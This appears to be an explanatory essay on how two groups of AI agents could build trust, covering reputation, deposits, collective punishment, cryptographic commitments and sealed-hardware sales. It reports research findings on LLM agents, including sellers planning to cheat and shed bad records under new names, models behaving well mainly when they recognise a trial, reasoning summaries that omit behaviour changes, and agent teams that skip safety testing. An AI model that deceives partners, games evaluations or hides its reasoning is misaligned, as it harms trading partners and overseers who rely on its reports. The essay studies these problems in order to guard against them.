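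Giving away digital goods is often a poor way to show good faith, because the giver keeps a copy. The software group could give the computing group a finished fix worth 10 to the computing group. If the computing group was never going to buy the fix, the software group loses nothing by giving it away, and an exploiter with the same fix could give it away too. The gift would still show that the software group can write a working fix. To show good faith, the software group would have to give up something it could otherwise use or sell, such as its own machine time.

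### Why friendly talk is a poor substitute

An exploiter loses almost nothing by talking, so in theory talk should not reassure anyone. In *Building and Measuring Trust Between Large Language Models*, Buyl, Fettach and colleagues (2025) examined how talk affects AI models. They tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, each paired with a copy of itself.

The researchers tried to build trust in several ways, none of which required the partner to do anything to earn it. In some runs, one copy of the model made friendly small talk with the other for three turns. In others, the model read a ready-made conversation, such as one between two gaming partners. In the rest, its instructions described the partner as a trusted colleague or mentor, with or without small talk.

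Buyl and colleagues then measured trust in three ways. They gave the model a psychological questionnaire with 18 questions, such as whether the partner was dependable. They offered it 36 investment decisions with budgets of $10, $1,000 or $100,000. And they checked how often the partner could persuade the model to change its answer to a contested question, using the same arguments each time.

Different measures of trust gave different results. After friendly talk, GPT-4o reported much more faith in its partner but invested hardly any more. Only Gemini became clearly more willing to invest. DeepSeek's answers to the questionnaire barely changed, and at higher stakes the attempts to build trust made it invest less. All three models became easier to persuade, although the arguments were no better than before. Across the different ways of building trust, the models' reported trust had either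 little correlation or a strong negative correlation with their behavior.

For the computing group, this is a reason to ignore what its own agents report about a partner. An agent that says it trusts the software group may not be willing to risk anything on that trust, and one that reports no change may still have become easier to manipulate. The group would do better to base the size of the next exchange on the number of past deliveries. It should also keep small talk away from the agents that decide, since an exploiter could use small talk to make them easier to persuade before asking for a larger exchange.

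These models date from 2024 and 2025, and the investments were hypothetical. Newer models may be less easily swayed. The experiment also did not let trust build over repeated exchanges, so it doesn't show how a model responds to a partner that reliably delivers.

### Partners that wait

Raising stakes gradually works least well against a very patient exploiter. If the exploiter values a gain next round at 99% of the same gain now, and earns nothing from honest exchange, the stakes can grow by only 1% a round and take about 230 rounds to rise tenfold. If it doesn't mind waiting at all, the stakes cannot grow. An AI system may well be this patient, because it does not age and its owner can leave it running at little cost.

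Most patient partners also value future trade the most, which keeps them honest if they profit from it. The dangerous ones want something that honest trade will never give them. Suppose the software group's real aim is to get into the computing group's machines and destroy data worth 90 to their owner. It could deliver good fixes for years at a small profit and lose little by waiting.

A trade at a low price can still put a lot at risk. Installing even a minor fix on the computing group's main system exposes all the data, so a partner that cheats in this trial could do as much damage as one that cheats in a full exchange. The group has to limit what a partner can access as well as how much it pays the partner, and should extend access as slowly as it raises the size of the exchanges.

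An exploiter that can recognise a trial doesn't need much patience. The students in the two-round games knew which round mattered, and most behaved accordingly. Some AI models also adjust their behaviour to what others will learn about them, as GPT Sol 5.6 and GLM 5.3 did in Perrault and Wilder's experiment. This suggests that good behaviour in an obvious trial may be weak evidence that these models can be trusted, though the experiment did not test trading partners that recognise a trial.

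The computing group could make its trials harder to recognise by letting the software group's test programs run on a machine that appears to hold valuable data but holds only worthless copies. This would tempt an exploiter as much as a real target while putting little at risk. If nine out of ten such machines are decoys and an exploiter cannot tell which, it has no reason to wait for a better opportunity, and nine times out of ten it will expose itself without doing harm. This is only an inference from the payoffs. Decoys could also damage trust, because an honest partner that discovers one may conclude that the computing group is the deceptive one.

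The groups may also be able to avoid large stakes. The computing group can provide forty nights of computing one night at a time and receive a small fix for each. It then never has more than 0.2 at risk, whatever the software group is planning, and it still gains the full 2 over forty rounds. But it gains only 0.05 per round, so it gains nothing if inspecting each fix uses up 0.05 worth of resources. Rising stakes are useful mainly where inspection takes a lot of resources or the goods cannot be divided.

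A group that trades in small pieces can still lose 0.2 many times over if the same exploiter keeps returning under a new name.

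## Holding a group answerable for its members

An exploiter can profit from new names only while the computing group judges each name separately. The computing group could instead hold the whole software group answerable for anything one of its agents does. It would then need to know only which group an agent belongs to, which helps when a hundred agents look alike from outside. But one agent's cheating could end trade between the computing group and the ninety-nine honest agents, which would hurt both sides.

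### Two ways to punish a cheat

In 1996 the political scientists James Fearon and David Laitin used a game-theory model to explain how neighbouring ethnic groups can cooperate. They described two arrangements and found real examples that fit each. In a spiral equilibrium, a quarrel between two people quickly draws in both groups, and fear of this keeps people honest. Under in-group policing, people ignore an offence by a member of the other group because they expect that group to find the culprit and punish it.

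Suppose each AI group has 100 agents, and each agent makes one full exchange with the other group per round. An agent that cheats an honest partner gets 10 instead of 2, a gain of 8. If the computing group responds by boycotting the software group for ten rounds, the 100 software agents lose 2 each per round, for a group total of 2,000. The software group is much better off fining the cheat more than 8 and compensating the victim. If it catches only half of its cheats, the fine has to be more than 16 to deter them.

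The threat of a boycott gives the software group a reason to police its members. To deter an owner from telling all 100 agents to cheat in the same round, the boycott must last at least five rounds, because the owner would gain 800 and the group earns that much from four rounds of trade. But the computing group's agents also each lose 2 a round during the boycott, and a software agent may doubt that they would give up 2,000 in response to a loss of 8.

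A boycott requires little information. The victim has to recognise the cheat's group, and the rest of the computing group has to hear about the cheating. Policing requires more, because the software group has to find out whether the complaint is true and which of its agents was responsible. An owner with complete logs can do this easily, while an owner without logs may have to guess.

Boycotts do far more damage than fines when an honest act looks like cheating, such as when a fix fails because of a programming error. The table assumes that every suspected cheat leads to either a ten-round boycott or a fine of 9 for the agent involved.

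| Honest exchanges that look like cheating | Rounds in which the groups still trade, with boycotts | Share of the group's earnings lost to wrongful fines |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 91% | 0.05% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 51% | 0.5% |
| 1 in 100 | 14% | 4.5% |

Larger groups suffer more from boycotts, because any one of their exchanges can set one off. With fines, a computing agent that receives 8 for every complaint has a reason to invent complaints, so the software group must check each one. The computing group does better to demand compensation than punishment, because it can see whether compensation arrived but not whether the software group punished the culprit.

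### Merchants who answered for their neighbours

Medieval merchants used the threat of collective punishment to make each town police its own citizens. In *The Empirical Method of Comparative and Historical Institutional Analysis*, the economic historian Avner Greif asks how traders from distant parts of Europe could lend to one another and order goods for later delivery when no impartial court had power over both sides. Most towns in western Europe were self-governing communes, and their courts served the interests of their own citizens.

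If a merchant failed to pay a debt abroad, the lender's court expected the merchant's home court to compensate the lender. If the home court refused, the lender's court seized the goods of any merchant from the same commune who was in town. A commune could avoid these seizures only by ending trade with the lender's commune. When that trade was worth more than the debt, the home court was better off giving the lender a fair hearing and making the debtor pay. Greif concludes that the courts' bias made trade between strangers possible, because each court wanted to protect its own community's trade.

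Seizing goods is a more believable threat than a boycott because the side that seizes them profits. In Greif's model, the lender's court gains even after some of the goods spoil in storage.

The arrangement also gives a merchant a reason to repay the last loan of his career. Without it, a merchant who will never trade again has no reason to repay, so nobody lends to him. He then has no future loans to lose by defaulting in the period before, so nobody lends to him then either, and in the model all lending collapses. A community outlives its members, however, and its court can still fine a merchant who has retired. An AI agent that expects its owner to shut it down is in the same position as the retiring merchant, but its owner usually still has future trade to lose.

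Merchants had to prove which commune they came from, at a time when forgery was common and documents had no pictures. Changing communes was slow because Genoa made newcomers wait three years for citizenship, and Venice required them to pay taxes for at least ten years before becoming citizens.

According to Greif's *Institutions and Impersonal Exchange* (2002), the system functioned throughout Europe. By the late thirteenth century it was in decline, at least in the areas he studied, partly because the trade it encouraged had made communes larger, more numerous and more varied. A commune with many possible partners loses less when one of them stops trading. Likewise, if the software group's agents could earn 1.95 per exchange elsewhere, they would lose only 50 in total from a ten-round boycott, instead of 2,000.

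Greif relies mainly on records from Florence and England. He acknowledges that the courts' bias against foreign merchants is hard to document, because a system that worked would have made biased courts behave fairly.

### What free names do to newcomers

Acquiring a Venetian identity took ten years, but an AI agent can get a new name in seconds. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) analyzes how free name changes affect cooperation. In its model, players meet at random each round to play a prisoner's dilemma. Two honest players earn 1 each, and a player who cheats an honest partner earns 2. Everyone can see each name's record. Some players leave after each round, and newcomers replace them.

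When names are permanent, players can deter deliberate cheating by dealing honestly with everyone except those who broke this rule in the previous round. But if players can change names freely, a cheat can return as a newcomer and avoid punishment. Players could respond by never cooperating again after a single offence by anyone. In theory this keeps everyone honest, but in a large population someone soon cheats by mistake, and cooperation ends.

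A sturdier solution is for established players to cheat newcomers some of the time, while newcomers must stay honest to become established. If one player in ten leaves each round, established players must cheat newcomers about 58% of the time to make changing names unprofitable. The population then loses about 5% of what complete honesty would earn. Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large population with occasional mistakes, no other stable arrangement does much better. Innocent newcomers suffer because nobody can distinguish them from cheats returning under new names.

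The dues that newcomers face in practice are usually milder. Friedman and Resnick describe eBay sellers who waited for a new buyer's cheque to clear before sending the goods, and playing-card traders who expected the person without a reputation to send first.

They also argue that dues waste less than having newcomers start with small trades, because dues benefit somebody. Dues could deter the exploiter that keeps returning under new names to cheat the computing group in one-night trials. Each such cheat gains it 0.25, a fortieth of 10. If every new name first had to give the computing group slightly more than 0.25 in money or machine time, the exploiter would lose more than it gained each time. An honest newcomer would recover its dues after about six one-night exchanges. The dues could not be a finished fix, because an exploiter could hand out copies of the same fix under every new name.

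A fixed fee works badly when some players are much richer than others. In one of Friedman and Resnick's examples, money matters a hundred times less to the rich players than to the poor ones. A fee would have to be above 100 to deter the rich from cheating, but a poor player expects to earn at most 10 from taking part. Between two AI groups, a fee high enough to deter a wealthy owner from cheating could shut out a small one.

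Friedman and Resnick propose letting each person obtain only one name. An intermediary checks who the applicant is and then signs the name without seeing it, as if signing the outside of a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside. Others know that a bad record will stay with its holder, although nobody learns who the holder is. For AI agents, the intermediary would have to give one name to each owner rather than to each agent, because an owner could create another agent whenever it needed a new name.

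There is some evidence that AI agents would exploit free names. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) simulated markets with ten sellers and ten buyers, all built on GPT-4o. Buyers learned a product's true quality only after paying. A seller earned 4 from an honest sale of a good product and 6 from passing off a poor one as good. Each market ran for ten rounds, and the sellers answered questions about their plans before they acted.

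When only buyers' ratings restrained the sellers, they showed these intentions, averaged over five runs:

| Plan | Sellers that showed the intention |
|---|---|
| Cheat in the final rounds | 100% |
| Shed a bad record by returning under a new identity | 63.4% |
| Exploit the early rounds, before sellers have a record | 43.4% |
| Build a good record on small sales, then cheat on larger ones | 23.2% |
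| Exploit the delay before new ratings appear | 16.2% |

The percentages measure intentions rather than actions, and GPT-4o dates from 2024. The market was also a weak test of reputation because buyers could afford everything on sale and bought it all, so a bad rating never lost a seller any business.

In a second version of the market, sellers could back a claim of high quality with a deposit of 8, which a cheated buyer could collect by paying 1. Sales of falsely advertised products fell from 45.8 to 14.0 per run, although total sales rose from 357 to 462. The deposits helped much less when sellers received messages about a price war, with 8.0 such sales per run compared with 9.8 without deposits.

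The software group could leave a single deposit with the store to cover all its agents, much as the goods of merchants abroad guaranteed their neighbours' debts. The store would compensate any cheated partner from the deposit, and the group would have to replace the money before trading again. A new name would be of little use without a deposit. The deposit would have to exceed 800 to deter an owner from cheating through all 100 agents at once.

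### Which copy to punish

A fine or a ban deters an agent only if the agent gives weight to what happens to whoever is punished. This may not hold for copies of an agent, because the copy that is punished may not be the one that cheated.

Perrault and Wilder found that GPT Sol 5.6 valued credits for another instance as highly as its own when the prompt called that instance its continuation or its fork, or described it as a different model with similar goals. It valued credits for most other models less. A fine on any close copy might therefore deter it about as well as a fine on itself.

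Shutdown may be a weaker threat. For an extra 100 credits, GPT Sol 5.6 usually let its own continuation be shut down, as if only the total number of credits mattered. If it treats copies this way elsewhere, an owner's threat to delete one copy would not deter it from cheating if another copy kept the proceeds.

How owners score their agents may also affect how well the agents police one another. When its prompt defined success as the average credits earned over many repeated runs, the usually generous Claude Fable 5.1 began to value credits for its own copies more than credits for others. An agent scored this way might be too lenient when judging a complaint against its own copy, although Perrault and Wilder did not test that.

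A group that polices its agents by reading their explanations could miss what drives the agents' behaviour, so records of what they did are safer evidence. For example, several changes in GPT Sol 5.6's behaviour were almost absent from the summaries of its reasoning.

Capable models tend to give a partner's own record more weight than its group label, but an individual record is useful only if the name keeps referring to the same agent. When agents are copies, it is usually better to hold their owner answerable. The owner remains when agents disappear, has money to pay compensation, and can correct the shared instructions that may have caused all the copies to cheat.

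### Naming an agent to check the others

A group can harm its partners even if none of its agents means to cheat, because each may leave the checking to the others. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine built on the same Claude model. In each team, a manager divided the work among eight programmers.

One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions asked that it catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Catching 95% of the cases in the test would cost at least $1,445 per patient, so the agents had to choose between patients' safety and cost.

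Teams built on Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, detected sepsis cases at a rate 59 percentage points lower than the model did on its own. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but only 1 to 5 points for the two weaker models. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the others. How a model behaves on its own, or in a team on another task, is therefore a poor guide to how a team built on it will behave.

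Agents in the sepsis teams were less likely to test the finished program, less likely to discover that it missed patients, and less likely to try to fix the problem once they discovered it. Srinivasan and colleagues estimated that these three differences explained 84% of the gap. On the news task, the same differences consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

Having agents review one another's work, giving them a group chat, and telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for safety did not reliably help. Naming one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program, worked better. On the sepsis task, this raised the share of cases caught by an estimated 26 percentage points over an ordinary team. A written safety specification from the manager raised it by 15 points, and the two together raised it by 32. The combination was the most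 reliable remedy on both programming tasks, though it only partly closed the gap for Opus 4.6 on the news task.

The software group could apply this by naming one agent to test every finished fix and giving it the power to stop a delivery. That agent could also receive complaints from outsiders. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, and the people at risk in their tests were patients and readers, so their results don't directly show that a named agent would protect a trading partner equally well.

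### Promises that bind every member

A group can also make rules about what its members may tell outsiders. *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems*, from the research organisation Forethought, proposes such rules for companies that develop AI. These companies routinely lie to their models in safety tests, so a model has good reason to doubt an honest offer. Under the proposal, companies would set aside a pair of markers and never knowingly put a false statement between them when addressing a model. They could continue their safety tests, and there would be a narrow exception allowing false statements between the markers in some tests on models trained not to rely on them.

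Only a few designated employees could use the markers. The company would filter the markers out of everyone else's messages and log every use. A compliance officer would check the log and publish a report each quarter, and the company would protect employees who exposed violations. Forethought also mentions a version in which the company signs a contract to pay penalties if it breaks the policy.

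The software group could adopt a similar rule for a few important statements, such as which tests a fix has passed. Only the agent responsible for testing could make them, and the group would pay compensation for any that proved false. Its other agents could go on bargaining and exaggerating without making these statements less credible. Such a narrow promise is also easier to enforce than a promise that 100 agents will always be honest.

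The main objection, which Forethought itself raises, is that the policy works only if the other side believes it is real. A developer controls most of what its model sees, so it could fake the policy, the reports and the public discussion of them. It could publish a code for checking the markers, but the model would probably need an outside tool to use it, and the developer could fake the tool's answer too. Forethought hopes that advanced models will be able to recognise genuine public discussion, or will think a company unlikely to go to the trouble of faking it.

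Two AI groups with different owners are in a better position, because neither controls what the other reads. The computing group can look up the software group's policy, ask former partners whether they received compensation, and confirm with the store that the deposit exists. Special hardware can also prove which program an agent is running. It is harder to check that the software group investigates complaints honestly and reports every violation. The computing group would need to see the software group's internal logs, which would also reveal its customers, prices and unsold fixes.

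## Revealing information only if a deal is reached

The software group could use conditional disclosure, in which the other side receives information only if it meets a stated condition, such as agreeing to a deal. This could let the group prove that it handles complaints honestly without exposing everything else in its logs.

### Why showing is risky

A buyer cannot tell what an idea is worth without seeing it, but once they have seen it, they no longer need to pay for it. The economist Kenneth Arrow described this paradox in 1962. It is why the store had to keep the software group's fix sealed while testing it.

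*NDAI* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the paradox with John Harrison, the English clockmaker who found a way to work out a ship's longitude at sea. After Harrison unveiled his clock, officials kept changing the conditions for the prize, and he waited forty years for his reward. Patents and non-disclosure agreements help only after someone misuses an idea, and the owner must then notice the misuse, prove it and sue. An AI agent can copy a fix in an instant, and the owner may never find out.

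Proving that one is strong or safe can be risky for a similar reason. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives the example of two countries on the verge of war over a territory. Country 1 offers a split without knowing whether country 2's army is strong or weak, and country 2 either accepts or fights.

An example shows how this leads to war. Suppose that the territory is worth 1, that each country loses 0.1 by fighting, and that country 2 wins 70% of the time if it is strong and 30% if it is weak. A strong country 2 then expects 0.6 from a war, and a weak one expects 0.2. Country 1 can offer 0.6, which country 2 would accept either way, or 0.2, which it would accept only if weak. The low offer is better for country 1 if it thinks the chance that country 2 is strong is below two in three. If country 2 is in fact strong, it rejects the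 low offer and fights, and the two countries together waste 0.2.

Country 2 could prevent the war by letting inspectors assess its army. But the inspectors would also learn which of two places is the weak point in its defences. Suppose that if country 1 launches a surprise attack on the weak point, it gains 0.1 and country 2 loses 0.3, but if it attacks the other place, it loses 0.2. Country 1 won't attack if it thinks the weak point is equally likely to be in either place, but it will attack if it knows which one it is. A strong country 2 that allowed inspection would end up with 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3, so it prefers to fight.

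Even a strong country has a good reason to refuse inspection here, so refusing doesn't show that a country is weak. Economists often expect refusal to look like weakness, which would lead countries to reveal whatever strength they can prove. The software group would face the same problem if it let outsiders inspect its machines to prove they were secure, because the inspectors would also find any remaining flaws.

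### Sealed prices, narrow proofs and protected chips

One old solution is to use a go-between. The poet Goethe once left a secret minimum price for a poem with his lawyer and asked his publisher to make an offer. But the lawyer told the publisher the price, so the publisher could offer exactly that. *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure* (Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski, 2026) recounts the story and shows how a seller can manage without a go-between.

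A **cryptographic commitment** works like a sealed envelope. It hides a piece of information and prevents its author from changing it before revealing it. Suppose the software group sells a minor fix at a whole-number price from 0 to 15, and the computing group must name the most it would pay before it learns the price. If the price is at or below that maximum, the computing group buys at that price. The software group has to commit to its price beforehand, because otherwise it could raise the price after hearing the maximum.

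If the price is 11, which is 1011 in binary, the software group commits to each of the four digits separately. Both groups know the numbers 2 and 3, and they keep only the remainder after dividing by 23. The software group commits to a 0 by raising 2 to a secret power, and to a 1 by raising 3 to a secret power. For the first digit, a 1, it picks the power 4. Since 3⁴ is 81, which leaves a remainder of 12, it sends 12.

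The computing group can't tell which digit the 12 hides, because 3⁴ and 2¹⁰ both leave a remainder of 12 when divided by 23. To open the commitment, the software group reveals that it raised 3 to the power 4. To cheat by claiming that it had used 2, it would have to find the power 10. That is easy with a number as small as 23, but real systems use numbers with hundreds of digits. Nobody knows how to find the matching power for numbers that large in a practical amount of time on an ordinary computer, although a large quantum computer could.

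**A zero-knowledge proof** convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose the computing group would pay at most 7. The software group then needs to prove that its price is higher without revealing that it is 11. It can do this by opening only the first binary digit, because prices from 8 to 15 start with a 1 and lower prices start with a 0.

If the computing group had named 5, opening that digit would have revealed too much, because it would also have ruled out prices of 6 and 7. Canetti and colleagues construct proofs that show only that the price is above the buyer's figure. Many such proofs use random challenges. A prover can answer every challenge if the claim is true, but has only a one-half chance of answering each one if it is false. A prover making a false claim therefore passes 20 challenges about once in a million attempts. Canetti and colleagues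 note that a smartwatch could run their simplest examples.

A buyer still has to know which statements to ask about. Stephenson and colleagues imagine a buyer who wants a forklift, receives proof that the item on sale can lift 10,000 pounds, and discovers after paying that it is an elephant. A proof can also give away part of the secret. During the Second World War, merely confirming that a controlled nuclear chain reaction was possible would have helped rival programmes avoid dead ends. If the software group proves that it has a fix for a specific fault, everyone who sees the proof learns that the fault exists.

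**A trusted execution environment** is a protected part of a computer chip that runs a program without letting the machine's owner read or alter it. The software group could use one to let the computing group check its logs. Both groups would first read a short program that counts complaints and compensation payments, prints the two totals and deletes everything else. The chip would then issue an attestation, a signed proof that exactly this program was running. The software group would check the attestation before sending its encrypted logs, because whoever ran the machine could otherwise substitute a program that copied them.

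The attestation covers the program but not the data. The software group could send in logs that left out most of the complaints, and the program would count what remained. CCTI's *Trust infrastructure for AI agents* presents a research centre, announced in November 2026, that is developing ways to tie confidential data to its source. A supplier's agent could then prove a claim about the supplier's finances or emissions to a manufacturer it has never dealt with. Similarly, the store that handles the groups' trades could sign a numbered receipt for every complaint, and the program could check that no number was missing.

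Protected hardware is practical today but gives weaker guarantees than cryptography, according to *Scaling Trust* (2026), a programme document from Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). ARIA considers the hardware suitable for low-stakes exchanges. The document describes one use, verifiable forgetting, in which a lender reads an applicant's financial history, makes a decision and then proves that it has deleted the data.

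### Binding rules that read each other

DiGiovanni and Clifton ask how well agents could cooperate if each could decide what to disclose based on what the others had committed to do. In their model, each agent submits a binding rule that determines how it acts and to whom it reveals its private information. Each rule can depend on the other agents' rules.

The two countries could avoid war by submitting the same rule. Under this rule, a country reveals everything, divides the territory according to strength and makes no surprise attack if the other country's rule is identical. Otherwise, it reveals nothing and does whatever limits the other country's payoff the most. With the figures above, a strong country 2 might receive 0.7 and country 1 might receive 0.3, which is 0.1 more than each would get by fighting. Country 1 would still learn where the weak point was, but it would already have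 bound itself not to attack.

DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such rules can sustain any feasible outcome in which every agent expects at least as much as it could get while the others punished it. These outcomes include all the efficient ones, in which no agent could do better without another doing worse. An agent gains nothing by submitting a different rule, because the others then punish it and withhold their information. In an earlier proposal, agents revealed their information unconditionally, so an agent that deserved punishment could use that information against the agents punishing it.

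Efficient bargaining is often impossible without verified disclosure. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite showed in 1983 that when a buyer and a seller each keep their valuation private, no procedure can in general guarantee that every worthwhile sale takes place, because each has a reason to misstate it to get a better price. DiGiovanni and Clifton's model avoids this problem because an agent can withhold its information but cannot falsify it.

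The theorem shows that good outcomes are possible but doesn't guarantee that agents will reach them. Mutual refusal, which gives the computing and software groups 0 each, meets the same conditions and is also stable. The groups would have to settle on the same plan beforehand. Otherwise, their rules could lead them to punish each other, as in Kokotajlo's example of two AI systems.

The result also requires that each agent can read the rule that really governs the other, can verify what the other reveals, and cannot break its own rule later. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that neither human institutions nor AI systems have these abilities to the necessary degree, and they present the result as an ideal to work towards.

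A rule that cooperates only with exact copies of itself would reject a partner whose rule differed by one harmless line. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore design a program that responds to the other program's behavior rather than its code. With a small probability, it discloses its information and cooperates without checking the other program. Otherwise, it simulates the other program, and discloses and cooperates only if that program would. The small chance of skipping the check keeps two such programs from simulating each other forever, but it also lets an exploiter gain a little.

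An agent that shares its code may reveal secrets it wants to protect. To prevent this, DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that agents put copies of themselves in a secure box, where the copies can read each other completely. The copies report only what the rules allow, and the box deletes its contents if any copy tries to send out more.

*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (Zhu, Subramanian et al., 2025) suggests that it may be impractical to make agents reveal their strategies or source code. Instead, each agent proposes its next action, everyone sees the proposals, and the joint plan becomes binding only if all accept it. The paper proves that this makes mutual cooperation stable in the prisoner's dilemma. The agents don't have to read each other's code, though something still has to enforce the plan. The method helps against cheating, but it doesn't solve Arrow's paradox, because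 a buyer can't learn from a binding promise to deliver a fix whether the fix works.

### A sale inside a sealed machine

Stephenson and colleagues propose a way to sell an idea without exposing it first. They call it an NDAI agreement, after the non-disclosure agreements (NDAs) that companies sign. It has five steps:

1. The seller has an idea and knows what it is worth. The buyer doesn't.
2. Each side decides whether to send an agent into a trusted execution environment. If either refuses, the seller reveals nothing.
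3. The buyer gives its agent a maximum budget, and the seller gives its agent the idea.
4. Inside the environment, the seller's agent shows the idea to the buyer's agent, and the two bargain over the price. Either can leave.
5. If both accept, the environment releases the idea to the buyer and the payment to the seller. If either leaves or time runs out, it deletes the whole session.

The buyer's agent sees the idea before agreeing to pay, but the buyer does not. People cannot negotiate this way, because a human negotiator who rejects the deal still remembers the idea.

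Suppose an idea is worth 0.8. Without the agreement, the seller could earn 40% of this, or 0.32, by exploiting the idea alone, and the buyer would earn nothing. The sale therefore adds 0.8 − 0.32 = 0.48. Stephenson and colleagues assume that the agents split this gain equally, so the price is 0.32 + 0.24 = 0.56 and the buyer keeps 0.24. In general, if the seller could earn a share α of the value alone, the price is (1 + α)/2 times the value. By the same rule, a fix worth 10 to the computing group and 8 to the software group would sell for 9.

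The agents don't have to be perfect. If the buyer's agent offers too little, the seller's agent refuses, and if the buyer's agent offers too much, its budget limits the buyer's loss. In one example, ideas are worth 0.5 on average and the seller is due 60% of the value. Without a budget limit, the buyer profits on average only if its agent's errors stay below 0.4, but a limit raises that threshold to 0.6. Half the deals still fail, because the seller's agent rejects any offer that is even slightly too low.

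The calculation treats the errors as random, but a seller's agent could also cause them deliberately by how it presents the idea. In Buyl and colleagues' experiment, small talk made the models easier to persuade. The secrecy would protect a manipulative agent, because the buyer would see only the final agreement, not the conversation that led to it.

### How valuable a secret the hardware can protect

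The companies that provide the hardware could try to steal the idea. To prevent this, the seller can encrypt the idea and divide the key among several providers, so that at least k of them would have to conspire to read it.

Suppose that k providers conspire to steal a secret worth V and share the proceeds equally. Each provider's breach has a chance p of detection, independent of the others, and detecting one breach exposes them all. The conspirators escape detection with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, in which case each gains V/k. Otherwise each pays a penalty of C. Conspiring is not profitable as long as

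(1 − p)ᵏ × V/k ≤ (1 − (1 − p)ᵏ) × C.

Multiplying both sides by k and dividing by (1 − p)ᵏ gives the value of the largest secret that is safe:

V = k × (1 − (1 − p)ᵏ)/(1 − p)ᵏ × C.

Stephenson and colleagues reach the same formula, but an intermediate line in their main text uses pᵏ as the chance of detection, which doesn't lead to that formula. The table gives the largest safe secret as a multiple of the penalty.

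| Chance of detecting one breach | 1 provider | 3 providers | 5 providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.005 | 0.045 | 0.13 |
| 10% | 0.11 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| 50% | 1 | 21 | 155 |

Adding providers deters conspiracy because each conspirator gets a smaller share and the conspiracy is more likely to be detected. When detection is unlikely, tripling the number of providers means they can safely be trusted with a secret about nine times as valuable.

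Stephenson and colleagues make a rough estimate for a secret that any three of five cloud companies could read by working together. They assume that each breach has a 0.5% chance of being detected, and that detection would destroy a company's secure computing business, which they value at $7.5 billion. They also assume that larger conspiracies are much easier to notice, which raises the chance of detecting three companies from 1.5% to 4.4%. On these figures, a secret worth up to about $1 billion is safe. If the breaches are independent, as in the table, the limit falls to about $340 million.

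A seller with a more valuable idea can still reveal part of it, up to the limit. Even the lower figure is far more than enough for a fix that saves a few nights of computing. But the calculation covers only dishonest providers, not outside attackers. An outsider who found a flaw in one chip design might be able to break into every provider that used it, and five providers with the same chips would then offer little more protection than one.

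### Agents that cannot tell whether they are protected

An NDAI agreement works only if the seller's agent is willing to reveal the idea inside the protected environment. A language model cannot observe the chip it runs on, so it has to rely on evidence from its instructions and tools. In *Security awareness in LLM agents*, Bottazzi and Park (2026) tested how models respond to this evidence.

Each of ten models played a seller's agent answering a buyer's question about an invention, in four versions of the test. In one, the instructions claimed no protection. In another, they stated that the agent was in a trusted execution environment. In the last two, the agent also had a tool for checking the attestation, which reported a pass in one and a failure in the other. Bottazzi and Park used ten inventions and ran every combination of model, invention and version five times, for 2,000 runs in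 total. Another model scored each answer from 0 (revealed nothing about the invention) to 1 (revealed everything).

| Evidence of protection | Average of all ten models | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.303 | 0.184 | 0.294 |
| A bare claim | 0.445 | 0.237 | 0.569 |
| A claim and a passed attestation | 0.468 | 0.640 | 0.163 |
| A claim and a failed attestation | 0.091 | 0.091 | 0.010 |

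On average, the bare claim raised disclosure by almost half, even though anyone can make one. The passed attestation added almost nothing to the average because the models reacted in opposite ways. Seven revealed more than they had on the bare claim, and three revealed less. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash revealed about 71% less after the attestation, which should have reassured them.

All ten models revealed less after a failed attestation than after a bare claim. The reduction ranged from 40% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 99% for Grok 4. Bottazzi and Park conclude that models can recognise danger but cannot reliably do what an NDAI agreement requires, which is to recognise safety.

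The evidence does not fully support that conclusion. None of the agents ran in a real trusted execution environment, and the attestation was just a tool's report of "true" or "false". A model that remained cautious after reading "true" may have been right to do so. Bottazzi and Park also treat disclosure as a measure of whether a model believes it is safe, but a model may withhold information for other reasons, such as keeping something to bargain with. Newer models have replaced many of the ones they tested.

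Before this experiment, Bottazzi and Park had tried this approach in Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances and then move their pieces. They expected players to form more and stronger alliances if their negotiations stayed secret unless they reached a pact. Instead, the AI players formed fewer and weaker alliances, exchanged fewer messages and played more selfishly. Bottazzi and Park suspect that the players didn't recognise that they were protected. Another possible reason is that secrecy doesn't make allies keep their word. In a sale, the environment can exchange the idea and the payment automatically, but an alliance depends on moves that players make later.

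The computing and software groups could avoid relying on their agents' judgement by using ordinary software to check an attestation's signature and compare the running program with the one both sides approved. Each owner could release its secrets to its agent only after the check had passed. The agent would still have to be willing to reveal the idea, so its instructions should state what it may show and when.

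### Keeping a secret without lying

An agent may have to explain a decision when the real reason for it is secret. *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) studied this situation in a simulated company where personal agents assigned tasks on behalf of four employees. Two data scientists, Alice and Carol, had to take one task each. One of the tasks meant working with Bob, whom both wanted to avoid because he had harassed them. They had told colleagues this in confidence, in messages their agents could read.

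Both agents therefore usually asked for the other task, and the agent chairing the discussion pressed them for concrete reasons. Alice and Carol were both better prepared for the task with Bob, so their agents had no good professional reason to offer. An agent could give the real reason and break a confidence, invent another reason, refuse to explain, or give up the task its employee wanted.

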